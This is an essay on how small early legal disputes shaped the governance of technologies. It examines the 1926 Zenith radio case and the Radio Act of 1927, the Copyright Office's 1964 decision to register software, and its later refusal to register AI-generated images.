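# Minor early disputes that shaped how new technologies are governed, and what they suggest for AI

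## What it means for a small early decision to govern a technology for decades

Some rules that govern a technology for decades began as answers to minor disputes in its first years. In December 1925 the Zenith Radio Corporation's station near Chicago broadcast on a wavelength and at hours that its federal licence did not allow. The following April the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois acquitted the company in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926), because the licensing statute gave the Secretary of Commerce no power to add such restrictions. Congress responded in 1927 by creating a new federal licensing system, and broadcasters in the United States still need a licence under its successor.

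Economists, political scientists and lawyers have studied how small events can have large, lasting effects, mostly under the name of path dependence. The subject has become practical again because courts, agencies and standards bodies are now settling the first disputes about artificial intelligence, such as whether anyone is the author of a picture that an image generator made. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects early technical and governance choices about AI to leave "foundational imprints" on later systems. Forecasts like this are best checked against older technologies, whose early decisions were made decades ago.

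### The terms

A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including small ones, and not only on present conditions. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. The engineer George Stephenson built early British railways at four feet eight and a half inches because he had worked with that width on coal tramways serving a few mines near Newcastle. Engineers have mostly favoured broader gauges ever since, yet over half of the world's railway routes use Stephenson's because of those early tramways, not because modern trains need it.

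Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, uses a mathematical model called the Polya urn to show how early chance can have such a large effect. A large urn holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The first draw moves the red share from one half to either two thirds or one third. The hundredth draw moves it by less than one percentage point, because the urn already holds 101 balls. The share eventually settles, but it may settle almost anywhere, so a hundred trials would probably end in a hundred different mixtures. Judges and legislators can see where a sequence is heading and try to change it, so whether early chance matters as much in law has to be checked against actual cases.

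Lock-in means that a rule or practice is hard to change even if many people would now choose another. Puffert describes a small model of this by the economist W. Brian Arthur. Each person gets 10 points for choosing the technique they prefer or 8 for choosing its rival, plus one point for every ten people who already use the one they choose. Once technique A leads by more than twenty users, even people who prefer B do better with A, so B attracts nobody new.

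Pierson treats being hard to reverse as part of path dependence. Jedlička separates the two ideas, which is more useful because a decision can shape everything that follows and still be easy to undo. Lock-in is also a matter of degree. In *Path Dependence and Legal Development*, Bell ties the scope for changing a rule to how many other parts of the law depend on it. An agency can quickly redesign a form, but it will struggle to withdraw a category that licences, contracts and later statutes depend on.

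A default is whatever applies unless someone decides otherwise, such as a browser setting, a legal presumption, or an office's standing practice. Defaults are easy to overlook because no one announces them. In the casebook *Technology Law* (2025), Rebecca Crootof and a co-author point out that keeping the status quo can be as consequential as making new law. They want officials to re-examine such choices regularly so that unsuitable rules do not become entrenched by accident.

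A precedent is an earlier court decision that later courts must follow (binding) or may find convincing (persuasive). Only the holding, the part of the decision that the court needed to settle the case, is binding. The Zenith judge, for instance, rested the acquittal on the wording of the statute. He also asked what standard Congress had set to guide the Secretary's discretion and hinted at constitutional trouble if there was none, but he left the constitutional question undecided. Hathaway, in *Path Dependence in the Law*, calls following precedent explicitly path-dependent, since each decision raises the probability that the next will take a particular form.

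The last term is "counterfactual", which means what would probably have happened if the decision had gone the other way. Every claim that a small decision mattered contains a counterfactual, usually unstated.

### Who makes the rules

The 94 federal district courts are the lowest of three levels in the American federal court system. They are the trial courts, which hear the evidence and decide who wins. Their rulings bind no other court, as Wayne, Painter and Mayer (2025) explain in *Which Court Is Binding?*, a Georgetown law school guide, though another judge may follow a ruling if its reasoning is persuasive. The Zenith decision came from a district court, so legally it settled only one company's case. It affected the whole industry because the attorney general's office soon came to the same conclusion, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts*.

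The courts of appeals sit above the trial courts, and twelve of them each cover a region. A ruling by one of these twelve binds every district court in its region, and the same court will depart from it later only for good reason. The ruling does not bind courts in other regions, so a federal statute can mean one thing in California and another in New York until the Supreme Court steps in, which it seldom does. According to the U.S. Courts website, the courts of appeals handle more than 50,000 cases a year, parties take at most a tenth of those to the Supreme Court, and the justices hear argument in fewer than 100. Many disputes never reach an appeal, because parties who settle a civil case give up the right to one. A single trial ruling may therefore be the only judicial answer to a question about a new technology for years, and lawyers will cite it because they have nothing better.

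Congress can override a ruling by any trial or appeal court with an ordinary statute, unless the ruling is based on the Constitution. It uses this power less than it could. According to Roll Call's *In Congress, a bipartisan annoyance with the Supreme Court* (2026), the last law Congress passed directly in response to a Supreme Court ruling came in 2009. After the Court began narrowing what inventors can patent in a series of decisions from 2010 on, lawmakers of both parties introduced bills for nearly a decade to change the result, and every one stalled. Congress responds to lower courts more readily than that record suggests, and most early disputes about a technology end in those courts.

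Even a successful override can be slow to take effect. *Communication Breakdown* (2020), by Brian Broughman and a co-author, compares citations to three groups of Supreme Court decisions: ones the Court later overruled, ones Congress overrode, and similar ones left undisturbed. Citations to the overruled decisions dropped fast. Citations to the overridden ones declined about as gradually as citations to the undisturbed ones, and ten years later courts still cited most of them as controlling. Some of those citations were surely proper, since an override may leave part of a decision standing, but the gap remained between overrides and overrulings of similar depth. One likely cause is a default in the two main legal databases, which flag a case chiefly when another court has rejected it. They took more than four years on average to flag a case that Congress had overridden.

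Congress leaves much of the detail to agencies. An agency that wants a binding rule must normally publish a proposal, give the public time to comment (typically at least 30 days) and respond to the comments. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) explains that the resulting rule can have the force of law. Guidance documents, including statements of how the agency interprets a statute, don't have to go through these steps. An official can therefore start a practice by deciding how to handle the first unusual application.

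For four decades courts had to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that duty in June 2024, and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. Courts still follow an older tradition, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024), of giving particular respect to a reading that officials adopted at about the time the statute passed. This favours early decisions when an agency is interpreting a new statute. It should do little for an agency that extends an old statute to a machine its drafters never saw, which is the more common situation with a new technology.

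Technical standards can work without the state. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's protocols, does not try to mandate or police their use. Alvestrand (2004) wrote in *IETF Mission Statement* that a standard offers anyone who wants to do a certain thing "the description of how to do it". One example is the standard for robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages automatically, which pages to leave alone. Martijn Koster defined the method in 1994, but the IETF did not publish it on its standards track until 28 years later, as *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, 2022). Even then, the IETF only "requested" that crawlers honour the rules, which it described as "not a form of access authorization". Such a standard gains force when enough people act on it, or when a court or legislature uses it.

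### Three tests

Path dependence started as an idea about small initial advantages. Page (2006) observes in *Path Dependence* that the term now covers almost any process in which someone can claim to find increasing returns, meaning that each step makes the next one in the same direction more attractive. A term that loose will fit any history. Asking the same three questions about every case makes the term harder to apply loosely.

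Whether a decision was small should be judged by the money involved, the number of parties and the press coverage at the time, because later fame makes any decision look important. Zenith's licence allowed it to broadcast for two hours on Thursday nights, and only when General Electric's Denver station did not want those hours. The penalty was a fine of up to $500 and loss of the apparatus. The dispute was tiny in money and number of parties, but less so in public attention. Radio World recounts that Zenith's head, Eugene McDonald, publicly called the Commerce Secretary, Herbert Hoover, a "radio czar", and that Hoover welcomed a "test case". Both men evidently knew that more than Thursday nights was at stake. Within about a year of the ruling, *The Courts Aid in the Radio Tangle*, in the magazine *Radio Broadcast*, was blaming the station for upsetting the whole system "almost singlehanded".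 That criticism came too late to count as attention at the time of the decision, but it shows how quickly a small matter can become a large one.

Was another outcome really available? In Zenith, a conviction was a realistic possibility, because the judge himself called the statute ambiguous on the question of hours and resolved the doubt in favour of the accused, as judges do in criminal cases. It is harder to know whether a conviction would have changed the longer-term outcome. An appeal court had already ruled in 1923 that the Secretary must license every applicant who met the statute's terms, so stations would have gone on multiplying, and Congress might well have stepped in within a few years anyway. Good evidence on this test is a divided vote, a rival proposal with real backing, or another country that answered the same question differently, rather than just an alternative we can imagine.

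An early decision still governs a technology if its framework remains in use, even if the decision itself and the body that first applied it are gone. The 1912 statute in the Zenith case is no longer in force, and the Federal Communications Commission replaced the commission that the U.S. Congress created in 1927 seven years later, in 1934. But the 1927 Act's principle remains that a licence permits the use of a channel, "but not the ownership thereof". A rule can also survive when another legislature copies it or officials apply it to a later technology.

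In a case that passes the first and third tests but fails the second, a small dispute triggered the decision, but something larger caused it. Such cases give no reason to watch small disputes closely.

### The cases

| Date | Matter in dispute | Decision | Framework that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1925–26 | A radio station's broadcasts outside its licensed wavelength and hours | A trial court denies the Secretary of Commerce the power to add restrictions | Radio Act of 1927, Communications Act of 1934 |
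| 1964 | A law student's application to register a computer program | The Copyright Office accepts programs despite its doubts | Copyright in software, which Congress confirmed in 1980 |
| 1974–76 | The safety of experiments that combine DNA from different organisms | The National Institutes of Health make guidelines a condition of their grants | Local biosafety committees and graded containment |
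| 1972–80 | A patent application for an oil-eating bacterium | The Supreme Court allows it, five votes to four | Patents on engineered organisms |
| 1979–84 | How long laboratories may grow human embryos | Advisory committees in the United States and Britain choose 14 days | A British statute of 1990 and similar limits elsewhere |
| 1986–87 | Which existing law covers engineered plants | The Agriculture Department applies its powers over plant pests | Federal oversight that turns on plant-pest risk |
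| 1994 | Crawlers that burdened web servers | Koster proposes robots.txt, and crawler operators adopt it voluntarily | An IETF standards-track text in 2022 |
| 1994–97 | Whether browsers should accept third parties' cookies (small identifying files) unasked | Browser makers leave them on, against the advice of a 1997 standard | Advertising built on tracking, and later European consent rules |
| 1995 | An anonymous post on the online service Prodigy accusing a brokerage of fraud | A New York trial court treats Prodigy as the publisher | Section 230, a 1996 statute shielding sites from liability for users' posts |
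| 2006–08 | Missing author credits in copied model-railway software | An appeal court holds that breaking an open licence's conditions can infringe copyright | Open-source licences that authors can enforce in court |

Not every case in the table passes all three tests. The bacterium case, for example, began as one inventor's patent application, but by 1980 it had reached the Supreme Court and was no longer obscure.

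Most of the cases come from the United States, where judges make much of the law and Congress seldom overrides the Supreme Court. The table also includes only decisions that lasted. It leaves out the small early decisions that officials reversed or everyone forgot, so it can't show how often such decisions last.

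## A court denies a regulator's power and Congress writes a new law: American radio, 1923 to 1934

### A law for ships

Congress wrote the Radio Act of 1912 for ships. Commercial radio then meant Morse code between vessels or from ship to shore, and the Senate committee behind the bill said its most important purpose was safety at sea. Davis (1927), who was the Commerce Department's solicitor, suspected in *The Law of Radio Communication* that the idea of licensing stations also came from the navigation laws. He quotes a House committee that compared the scheme to the existing one for documenting merchant ships. The committee also said that the Secretary of Commerce would have no discretion over who received a licence.

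The Act divided wavelengths among classes of user, but not among the stations within a class, because in 1912 there were enough for everyone. The government got 600 to 1,600 metres, ships and shore stations mainly used 300 and 600, and amateurs could have anything below 200. Every licence had to state the station's hours and the wavelength "authorized for use by the station for the prevention of interference". This could mean that the Secretary had the power to give each station its own wavelength, or that he only copied onto the licence what Congress had already authorized in the Act.

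Regular broadcasting began in November 1920, and by the end of 1922 there were 576 stations (Hazlett, 1990, *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*). The Commerce Department put them all on one wavelength, and later on two, so neighbouring stations had to take turns or interfere with each other.

An appeal court first ruled on the regulator's power in a case about telegraphy. The Intercity Radio Company ran a telegraph station in New York City, and in 1921 Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce, refused to renew its licence. According to Bethel University's *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co., Inc*, he argued that he could find no wavelength on which the company would not disturb other stations. In February 1923 the Court of Appeals of the District of Columbia ruled that Hoover had to license every qualified applicant but could choose the wavelength. The case went on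 to the Supreme Court, but the company dismantled its station before the justices reached the case, and they dismissed it without ruling on the dispute.

Hoover built a national system using the power the court had left him, to assign wavelengths. A month after the ruling he called a conference of radio interests, which recommended a separate channel for each station, and he began assigning them. Each channel took up 10 kilocycles (now called kilohertz), so the broadcasting band had room for 95. The United States left six of those to Canada and had 89 for its more than 500 stations. Once the channels were full, Hoover stopped granting new licences, although the court had ruled that he could not refuse them.

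People who wanted to broadcast therefore bought existing stations, and the department transferred the licences. In practice, wavelengths already had owners, whatever their legal status. The *Chicago Tribune* bought a station for $50,000 in 1924. When the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) bought the New York station WEAF for $1 million in 1926, $800,000 of the price was for the channel, according to Hazlett.

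### The Zenith ruling and the months without rules

Zenith, unhappy with the two hours a week its station WJAZ had, moved the station to one of the Canadian channels. The magazine Radio Broadcast called WJAZ the first station to break the "gentleman's agreement" with Canada. The trial court in Chicago acquitted the company in April 1926. Davis points out that the judge contradicted the Intercity ruling on wavelengths without mentioning it.

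Hazlett finds it telling that Hoover did not appeal, but that point is weaker than it looks because American prosecutors generally cannot appeal an acquittal. Hoover could still have kept assigning wavelengths elsewhere and looked for a better test case, since the Chicago ruling bound no other court and the only appeals court to consider the question had sided with him.

Instead he asked the Justice Department what his powers were. On 8 July 1926 William Donovan, the acting Attorney General, replied that the Secretary could not assign wavelengths to individual stations, fix their hours, limit their power or put an expiry date on a licence. Hoover then stopped assigning wavelengths, and each licence recorded whichever one the applicant had picked.

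Davis, who dedicated his book to Hoover, says there was little interference among the 528 stations on the air that July. He gives two counts for the following January, 611 and 671. By the spring the new Federal Radio Commission (1927) had 732 stations to fit into 89 channels. It found 41 American stations on or overlapping Canada's wavelengths. Another 129 were broadcasting between the regular channels, where each interfered with the channels on both sides as well as its own.

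Hoover did little to limit the damage. He had held an industry conference every year from 1922 to 1925 but held none in 1926, and he turned down broadcasters who asked him to regulate by common consent. Hazlett quotes a press report from May 1926 in which radio officials at the Commerce Department welcomed the Zenith ruling because it would force Congress to act. He concludes that Hoover let the disorder grow on purpose. The evidence is circumstantial. Any official who believed Donovan's opinion would have stopped assigning wavelengths, but that belief doesn't explain as well why Hoover refused to help stations that wanted to cooperate.

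### The alternative: ownership by prior use

Some broadcasters went to court rather than wait for Congress. WGN, the *Chicago Tribune*'s station, broadcast on 990 kilocycles, and the newspaper printed its programmes every day. In September 1926 another Chicago station, WGES, moved to a nearby frequency. The Tribune sued in an Illinois trial court (*Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station*).

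Judge Francis Wilson agreed with Donovan that the 1912 Act left stations free to choose their wavelengths. He inferred that Congress had not taken over the regulation of broadcasting, so state courts could still protect a station's rights. To decide what those rights were, he drew analogies with rights to river water and with trade names, where a business that has made a name known to the public can stop a rival from using it. WGN had spent money and time teaching listeners where to find it, and Wilson held that in those circumstances "priority of time creates a superiority in right". On 17 November he ordered the newcomer to stay at least 50 kilocycles away from WGN until a final hearing.

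This rule was workable, and in 1927 the Federal Radio Commission chose the same 50-kilocycle gap for stations in the same city. Other stations soon filed similar claims, and Davis argued that if a higher court supported the decision, it would protect businesses from what people called wavelength piracy. But Wilson's order was temporary and came from a single state trial court, while radio signals crossed state lines every night. Nobody knows whether dozens of state judges would have arrived at a consistent set of rights.

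Wilson's rule also resulted from the Zenith ruling. If Hoover had still been assigning wavelengths, WGES would not have been free to change wavelength, and WGN would not have needed to sue.

Congress quickly closed off this route. A joint resolution approved on 8 December, three weeks after Wilson's decision, required broadcasters to waive any claim to own a wavelength. The *United States Radio Act of 1927*, which President Coolidge signed on 23 February, made the waiver permanent. Applicants for a licence first had to give up any claim against the government's regulatory powers based on "previous use" of a frequency.

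### What the Radio Act set up

The Act gave a five-member Federal Radio Commission every power that Donovan had said Hoover lacked. The commission could grant a licence only if "public interest, convenience, or necessity would be served", and a broadcasting licence could last at most three years. Licensees needed official consent to transfer a licence.

Congress meant most of the commission's powers to pass to the Secretary of Commerce after a year, but it kept postponing the transfer. President Roosevelt wanted a single agency for all communications, and the Communications Act of 1934 replaced the commission with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Hazlett calls the act's broadcasting provisions "virtually identical" to those of the 1927 law.

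In practice the new commission restored much of what Hoover had built. It sent stations back to their old channels and refused to widen the band. It also adopted a version of Wilson's principle. In its 1929 report, which Hazlett quotes, the commission wrote that between two otherwise equal stations, the one with the longer record of continuous service had the better claim, but that this was "not a doctrine of vested rights". Favoring the earlier station was now a policy that officials could set aside.

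Under this arrangement, the government gave away the channels for decades, and station owners went on selling them to each other. *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett, 1995) lists more than twenty failed attempts to charge for them. A committee of the American Bar Association proposed a licence fee in 1927, the year of the Act. A fee bill passed the House in 1932 but went no further. In the early 1970s the FCC imposed fees on its own initiative, until the courts ruled that it had no authority to charge them and made it refund the money.

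Congress allowed lotteries in 1981, and the FCC used them to award about 1,400 licences for mobile telephone service, which drew nearly 400,000 applications. Congress did not permit auctions until 1993. The first began on 25 July 1994, 67 years after the Radio Act, and by March 1995 the auctions had raised more than $8 billion. Congress excluded over-the-air radio and television. Hazlett argues that giving away valuable licences gives officials influence over what the owners broadcast, since the owners have so much to lose. This would explain why auctions came first to pagers and mobile phones, where officials had less interest in the content.

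### Weaker free-speech rights for broadcasters

The Radio Act required a station that gave airtime to one candidate for office to offer equal opportunities to the others, a duty no newspaper had. It also prohibited censorship. But Henry Bellows, one of the first commissioners, told the League of Women Voters in April 1927, within weeks of taking office, that the shortage of channels forced on the commission what was in effect "a censorship of the most extraordinary kind". The commission had to decide who could broadcast at all by judging how useful each station was to the public.

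The Supreme Court accepted this in 1943, when the radio networks challenged FCC rules on their contracts with local stations. It held that refusing someone a licence on public-interest grounds did not deny them free speech. In 1969, in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC*, the Court upheld the fairness doctrine, which made stations air opposing views on public controversies until the FCC repealed it. The Court reasoned that if a hundred people want to broadcast and there are only ten frequencies, ninety must stay off the air, so the ten who get licences have no right to "snuff out the free speech of others" (quoted in Moss and Fein, *Radio Regulation Revisited*, 2003).

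According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, such rules would be unconstitutional for print. People still disagree about whether they helped. In a discussion reported in Broadband Breakfast's *From the Beginning, Politics Triggered Broadcasting*, Hazlett argued that the fairness doctrine discouraged stations from covering controversy, because a station that avoided disputed subjects owed nobody free time. Another speaker, Perlman, replied that it made local stations pay attention to civil rights, feminist and environmental groups they might otherwise have ignored.

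In these judgments the Court relied surprisingly heavily on the months after the Zenith ruling. The 1943 opinion attributed the need for regulation to "the plight into which radio fell prior to 1927". In *Red Lion* the Court said that the private sector had been left to allocate frequencies before 1927 and that chaos was the result. This is poor history, because the Commerce Department assigned the wavelengths for most of that period, and the worst of the chaos came in the seven months when nobody could assign or own one. The Court treated a short breakdown in the law as evidence of what happens without regulation, though it might well have reached the same result from the shortage of channels alone.

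### Why Congress chose licences over ownership

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959) that the system rested on lawmakers' mistaken belief that scarce frequencies and interference between stations required the government to choose the broadcasters. Land is scarce too, and two people cannot grow wheat and park cars on the same field. The usual remedy is to give someone exclusive rights to the field and let people buy and sell those rights. Coase thought Congress had never seriously considered doing this with radio.

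The record of the hearings counts heavily against him, because the men involved understood ownership well enough and did not want it. In early 1926 Davis told a Senate committee that stations were sold with their wavelengths and that the department recognised the sales. Senator James Couzens objected that anyone who bought the apparatus would control the channel. After the Act passed, Representative Wallace White, who had written the House bill, said that some members had long expected the courts to give priority to whoever used a wavelength first.

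Hazlett sees a bargain in which established broadcasters got protection from newcomers, free of charge, and politicians got a say over an influential new medium. His best evidence is that the industry got what it asked for. At the 1925 radio conference, the broadcasters wanted no new licences and voted against widening the band, although more channels would have relieved the crowding. The commission also refused to widen it. Colleges and other non-profit broadcasters had supported regulation in the hope of special treatment, but the number of educational stations fell from 98 in 1927 to 43 in 1933.

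Moss and Fein accept that broadcasters gained, but they think Congress had a better reason. Lawmakers feared that a few owners would control what one of them called "the most potent political instrument of the future". Representative Luther Johnson said that if a trust bought every newspaper in the country, somebody could start another, but nobody could add a radio station once the channels were full. A market in frequencies would not have addressed this fear, just as a market in votes would be bad for democracy even though it would get votes to the people who value them most. Moss and Fein also point to the ban on foreign owners, which reduced the number of possible buyers for a station. It is hard to see why incumbents would have bargained for that.

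Speeches cannot prove sincerity, as Moss and Fein admit, and the Act did not prevent concentration. By the end of 1938, according to the Federal Judicial Center, stations affiliated with the national networks used 97 per cent of the country's night-time broadcasting power. But in 1941 the FCC used its public-interest powers to issue rules that loosened the networks' hold on local stations, and the Supreme Court upheld them in 1943. Hazlett is more convincing about who benefited in the early years, and Moss and Fein about why so many legislators with nothing to gain from RCA's profits voted for the Act. The two accounts are compatible, since people can support the same bill for different reasons.

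A narrower dispute is whether the Oak Leaves decision prompted Congress to act. Hazlett wrote in 1990 that it "ignited legislative activity" because Congress feared losing control of the airwaves to private owners. Twight (1998), in *What congressmen knew and when they knew it*, replied that Congress had begun moving towards a law months before Wilson ruled. Hazlett (1998), in *Oak Leaves and the origins of the 1927 Radio Act*, answered that the case "helped motivate Congress" and that Twight's evidence supported his own account.

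"Helped motivate" is a much weaker claim than "ignited", and Twight seems right about the chronology. In January 1926, three months before the Zenith ruling and ten before Oak Leaves, Senator Robert Howell proposed making broadcasters disclaim any ownership of the airwaves. He wanted to force such claims into the open "now, and not 25 years from now". Wilson's decision cannot have given members the idea, though it may still have made them hurry, as White's remark about the courts suggests.

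### How much the Zenith ruling changed

Most of what went into the Radio Act had been proposed before the Zenith ruling. Hoover had been asking for legislation since the early 1920s, and the broadcasters' association had endorsed a public-interest test for licences in November 1925. But Congress felt no urgency, and three radio bills had passed one house since 1923 and died in the other. Hoover recalled in his memoirs that members kept asking why they should bother when the voluntary system was working so well. After the ruling they could no longer make that argument, and Coolidge blamed "the decisions of the courts" when he asked Congress for a law in December.

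A conviction would have left in place both the Intercity ruling and the pressure for a new law. According to Moss and Fein, no other country left broadcasting frequencies to the market, which suggests that governments moved towards control for much broader reasons than one Chicago judge's ruling.

Even so, a delay might have mattered, because buyers were already paying large sums for channels and Davis was telling senators that these investments deserved some protection. A few more years of trading could have made it much harder for Congress to insist on a waiver. This is speculation, but it is the most plausible way a conviction could have led to a different American radio law.

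The dispute was small and the framework has lasted, so the case passes the first and third tests, but it is weak on the second. A conviction would probably have changed the date of the Radio Act more than its contents. Ownership by prior use was a real alternative, since a court had adopted it and stations were relying on it, but Congress was already set against it. Zenith's acquittal also might have had no national effect if Donovan had preferred the Intercity decision, or if Hoover had kept assigning wavelengths outside Chicago.

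## A registration office decides what counts as authorship: software in 1964 and AI-made works now

Computer programs came under American copyright because officials at the Copyright Office, the part of the Library of Congress that examines and registers copyright claims, decided in the applicants' favour. That left nobody with much reason to sue, whereas the Zenith dispute reached a judge because an official had tried to restrict a radio station.

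A lot depends on copyright registration. Rosen explains in *Examining Copyright* that American creators must apply, and wait for an answer, before they can sue anyone for infringement. If they registered promptly, the court presumes that their copyright is valid, and they can claim up to $150,000 for an intentional infringement without proving their losses. In 1964 a certificate carried less weight, because the presumption of validity came only with the Copyright Act of 1976. But a refusal did more harm. An applicant the Office rejects today can still sue a copier and ask the judge to decide whether the work qualifies, which was not possible before the 1976 Act.

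### Three applicants and the rule of doubt

On 30 November 1961 North American Aviation, an aircraft manufacturer, sent the Office a computer program on magnetic tape. According to Mostly IP History's *Fifty-Five Years of Software Copyright* (2019), this application started the Office's inquiry into software. The application was still pending more than two years later because the program was complex and the company had procedures left to complete.

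In April 1964 John Banzhaf, a law student at Columbia University, sent two short programs to the Copyright Office to find out how registration might work. One was on tape, and the other was a printout in the *Columbia Law School News* of 20 April. The Office would normally have accepted a contribution to a newspaper, so the printout was harder to put off. The Office had a policy on registering programs within a month of that issue.

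The announcement of 19 May 1964 identified two legal questions. One was whether a program is the "writing of an author", as copyright law requires. The other was whether something that only a machine reads, such as a tape, is a "copy" that the Office can accept. Officials called both "doubtful questions", but said their policy, which lawyers call the rule of doubt, was to resolve doubtful issues in favour of registration wherever possible.

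The Office would therefore register a program as a "book" on three conditions. The program had to involve enough selecting, arranging and writing to be an original work. The owner had to have published it with a copyright notice, and had to deposit a version that people could read, so a company that had published only a tape had to add a printout. In *The Copyrightability of Computer Programs*, a 1965 prize essay, Nelson interpreted the Office as leaving the real decision to the courts.

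Three programs were on the register before Banzhaf's, which many accounts assumed were the first. Mostly IP History reports them in a note added in 2021, after the copyright scholar William Patry pointed them out. On 1 February 1963, a division of General Dynamics registered a program for modelling neutron diffusion, and the company registered two more in early 1964. Examiners had evidently been accepting some programs, perhaps without noticing the legal problem, while their colleagues were still considering whether the law allowed it. But Banzhaf's applications led the Office to state a general policy that other companies could rely on.

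### The piano-roll precedent

The main legal obstacle was a 1908 Supreme Court decision, *White-Smith Music Publishing Co. v. Apollo Co.* Apollo made perforated paper rolls that caused a player piano to perform a tune, and a music publisher sued it for copying. The justices unanimously held that the rolls were "parts of a machine" and not copies of the music, and left it to Congress to change the law. A stack of punched cards, the usual medium for programs in 1964, was much like a piano roll.

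George Cary, the Office's second-in-command, wrote that there was "a reasonable doubt" whether the precedent applied to cards or tape. Digital Law Online's *Copyright of Computer Programs*, a treatise by Lee Hollaar, gives the reasoning that someone who knew the code could read a punched card or print out its contents. Nelson had considered this argument and thought it stretched the constitutional word "writings", perhaps to the point of distortion. Nelson believed that an average court would probably reject it, and that the Office was therefore wise to insist on a readable version.

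The Office was meanwhile refusing to register sound recordings because of the same precedent, and it continued to do so for another eight years. This suggests that officials could have used *White-Smith* to keep programs out too. But anyone can print a program, whereas even an expert can't read the grooves of a record. Congress had also dealt with recorded music in 1909, when it gave composers a right over recordings of their work and gave record makers nothing, so the Office had less doubt to resolve. Still, the rule of doubt left officials a good deal of choice, because they also decided which questions were doubtful.

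### From office practice to treaty

Few companies registered their programs. Mostly IP History describes the later registrations as "hardly an avalanche", and a national commission counted only about 1,200 by the start of 1977, most of them from IBM and Burroughs. According to Hollaar, software developers still began putting copyright notices on their programs, often without registering them, mainly because they had seen others do it.

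Congress was rewriting the copyright statute during these years but did not settle the question. The *Final Report* of the National Commission on New Technology Uses of Copyrighted Works describes an August 1964 meeting at which a lawyer, Morton David Goldberg, asked whether programs were "copyrighted works" under the draft bill. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, replied that no problems were more difficult or important. He said the drafters had deliberately avoided mentioning computers so that courts could apply general language to whatever came along. In 1967 a House committee also warned of "the dangers of legislating prematurely".

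The practice came under threat that year. EDUCOM, a group of universities that planned to build a computer network, devoted an issue of its bulletin to software and copyright. Supporters of software copyright accused EDUCOM and its allies of wanting a moratorium until a national commission could study the question. They argued that this would effectively kill the software industry, and they won. Congress did not create the commission, known as CONTU, until the end of 1974, and it reported in July 1978. A moratorium that waited for its report would have lasted eleven years.

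By 1978 Congress had largely settled whether copyright covered programs. The 1976 Act defined literary works broadly enough to include them, and the House report on the bill mentioned them by name. CONTU recommended that the law define a computer program and let anyone who rightfully possessed a copy load it into a computer and make a backup. The novelist John Hersey, one of the commissioners, dissented. He argued that a program in the form that runs a computer is a working part of the machine and communicates nothing to people, much as the Supreme Court had reasoned about piano rolls.

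Congress enacted the recommendations in December 1980 in a bill about patents and trademarks. CONTU's text gave these rights to the "rightful possessor" of a copy, but the statute gives them to its "owner", a change that nobody explained. In 1993 a federal appeal court said that customers who license their software don't own it. A repair company therefore could not rely on these rights when it switched on a customer's computer and loaded a licensed program. Congress added an exception for repairs in 1998 but kept the word "owner".

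In 1964 the Office had required a version of a program that people could read. *Apple Computer v. Franklin Computer* (1983) established that copyright also covers machine code. Franklin had copied Apple's operating system so that its computers could run software written for the Apple II. The trial judge was unsure whether copyright applied and refused to order Franklin to stop, but the federal appeals court in Philadelphia reversed the decision. It held that copyright covers programs stored on a chip, and operating systems as well as applications. The judges relied on the 1980 amendment and CONTU's report, so they did not have to decide whether the Office had been right in 1964.

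Trade negotiators then wrote the rule into the TRIPS agreement of 1994, which requires members of the World Trade Organization to protect programs "as literary works". The United States could no longer replace software copyright with something else by statute alone without breaking the treaty. Mostly IP History notes that in 2019 the Office was still registering programs as if they were printouts of source code.

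### Whether Congress would have protected software anyway

Stephen Breyer, a Harvard law professor who later joined the Supreme Court, argued in *The Uneasy Case for Copyright* (1970) that programs did not yet need copyright. Most were written for a single customer or came with the hardware, and sellers could protect themselves by contract. Hollaar's account of the early industry largely supports this. But a contract does not bind a stranger who obtains a copy, and this became a serious weakness once companies sold the same program to thousands of people. Breyer was probably right about the industry of the 1960s, and software's later success does not prove that copyright caused it.

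A refusal to register programs in 1964 would have met strong resistance. Nelson cites an estimate that companies were spending $2 billion a year on developing programs, and the Patent Office was rejecting patent applications for them as mere mathematics or ideas. General Electric was already making suggestions to the drafters of the copyright bill about how to protect programs. Congress would probably have given software some protection within a decade or two.

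Congress might have written a limited law for software, as it did for sound recordings. The Copyright Office had refused to register recordings for decades before Congress protected them in a 1971 statute, which gave them fewer rights than other works. A record company could stop people from selling pirated copies, but it could not charge radio stations for playing its records. Japan's trade ministry drafted a similarly limited law for software in the early 1980s, which would have protected programs for only 15 years, but dropped it under American pressure.

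The 1964 decision therefore meets the second test, whether another outcome was really possible, better than Zenith's acquittal does. It probably had little effect on whether software got legal protection, but it may well explain why programs have the same kind of right as novels, for the same number of years.

### The opposite answer for AI-made works

In 2022 the artist Kris Kashtanova registered *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic with pictures from the image generator Midjourney. Officials reviewed the registration when they learned how Kashtanova had made the pictures, and in February 2023 they replaced it with a narrower one. The new registration covers the text and the arrangement Kashtanova chose, but not the images (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*).

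The Office published guidance for all such applications the following month. Applicants must disclose AI-generated material and claim only what a person contributed. The guidance compares a prompt to a client's instructions to a commissioned artist: the client says what the picture should show, but the artist decides how to draw it. The Office later asked for public comments and received more than 10,000, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It kept its position, on the ground that prompts alone don't give users enough control over the result with the tools now available. (Whether developers may train models on copyrighted works is a separate question, which other lawsuits are about.)

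Officials did not give applicants with AI-made pictures the benefit of the doubt. In 1964 everyone accepted that a person had written Banzhaf's programs, and the doubt was whether a program was the kind of work that could be registered. Pictures clearly are, but it is unclear whether an AI-made picture has a human author. Mistaken registrations would also do more harm now, because a certificate brings a presumption of validity that it did not bring in 1964, and one person with an image generator can produce thousands of pictures to register.

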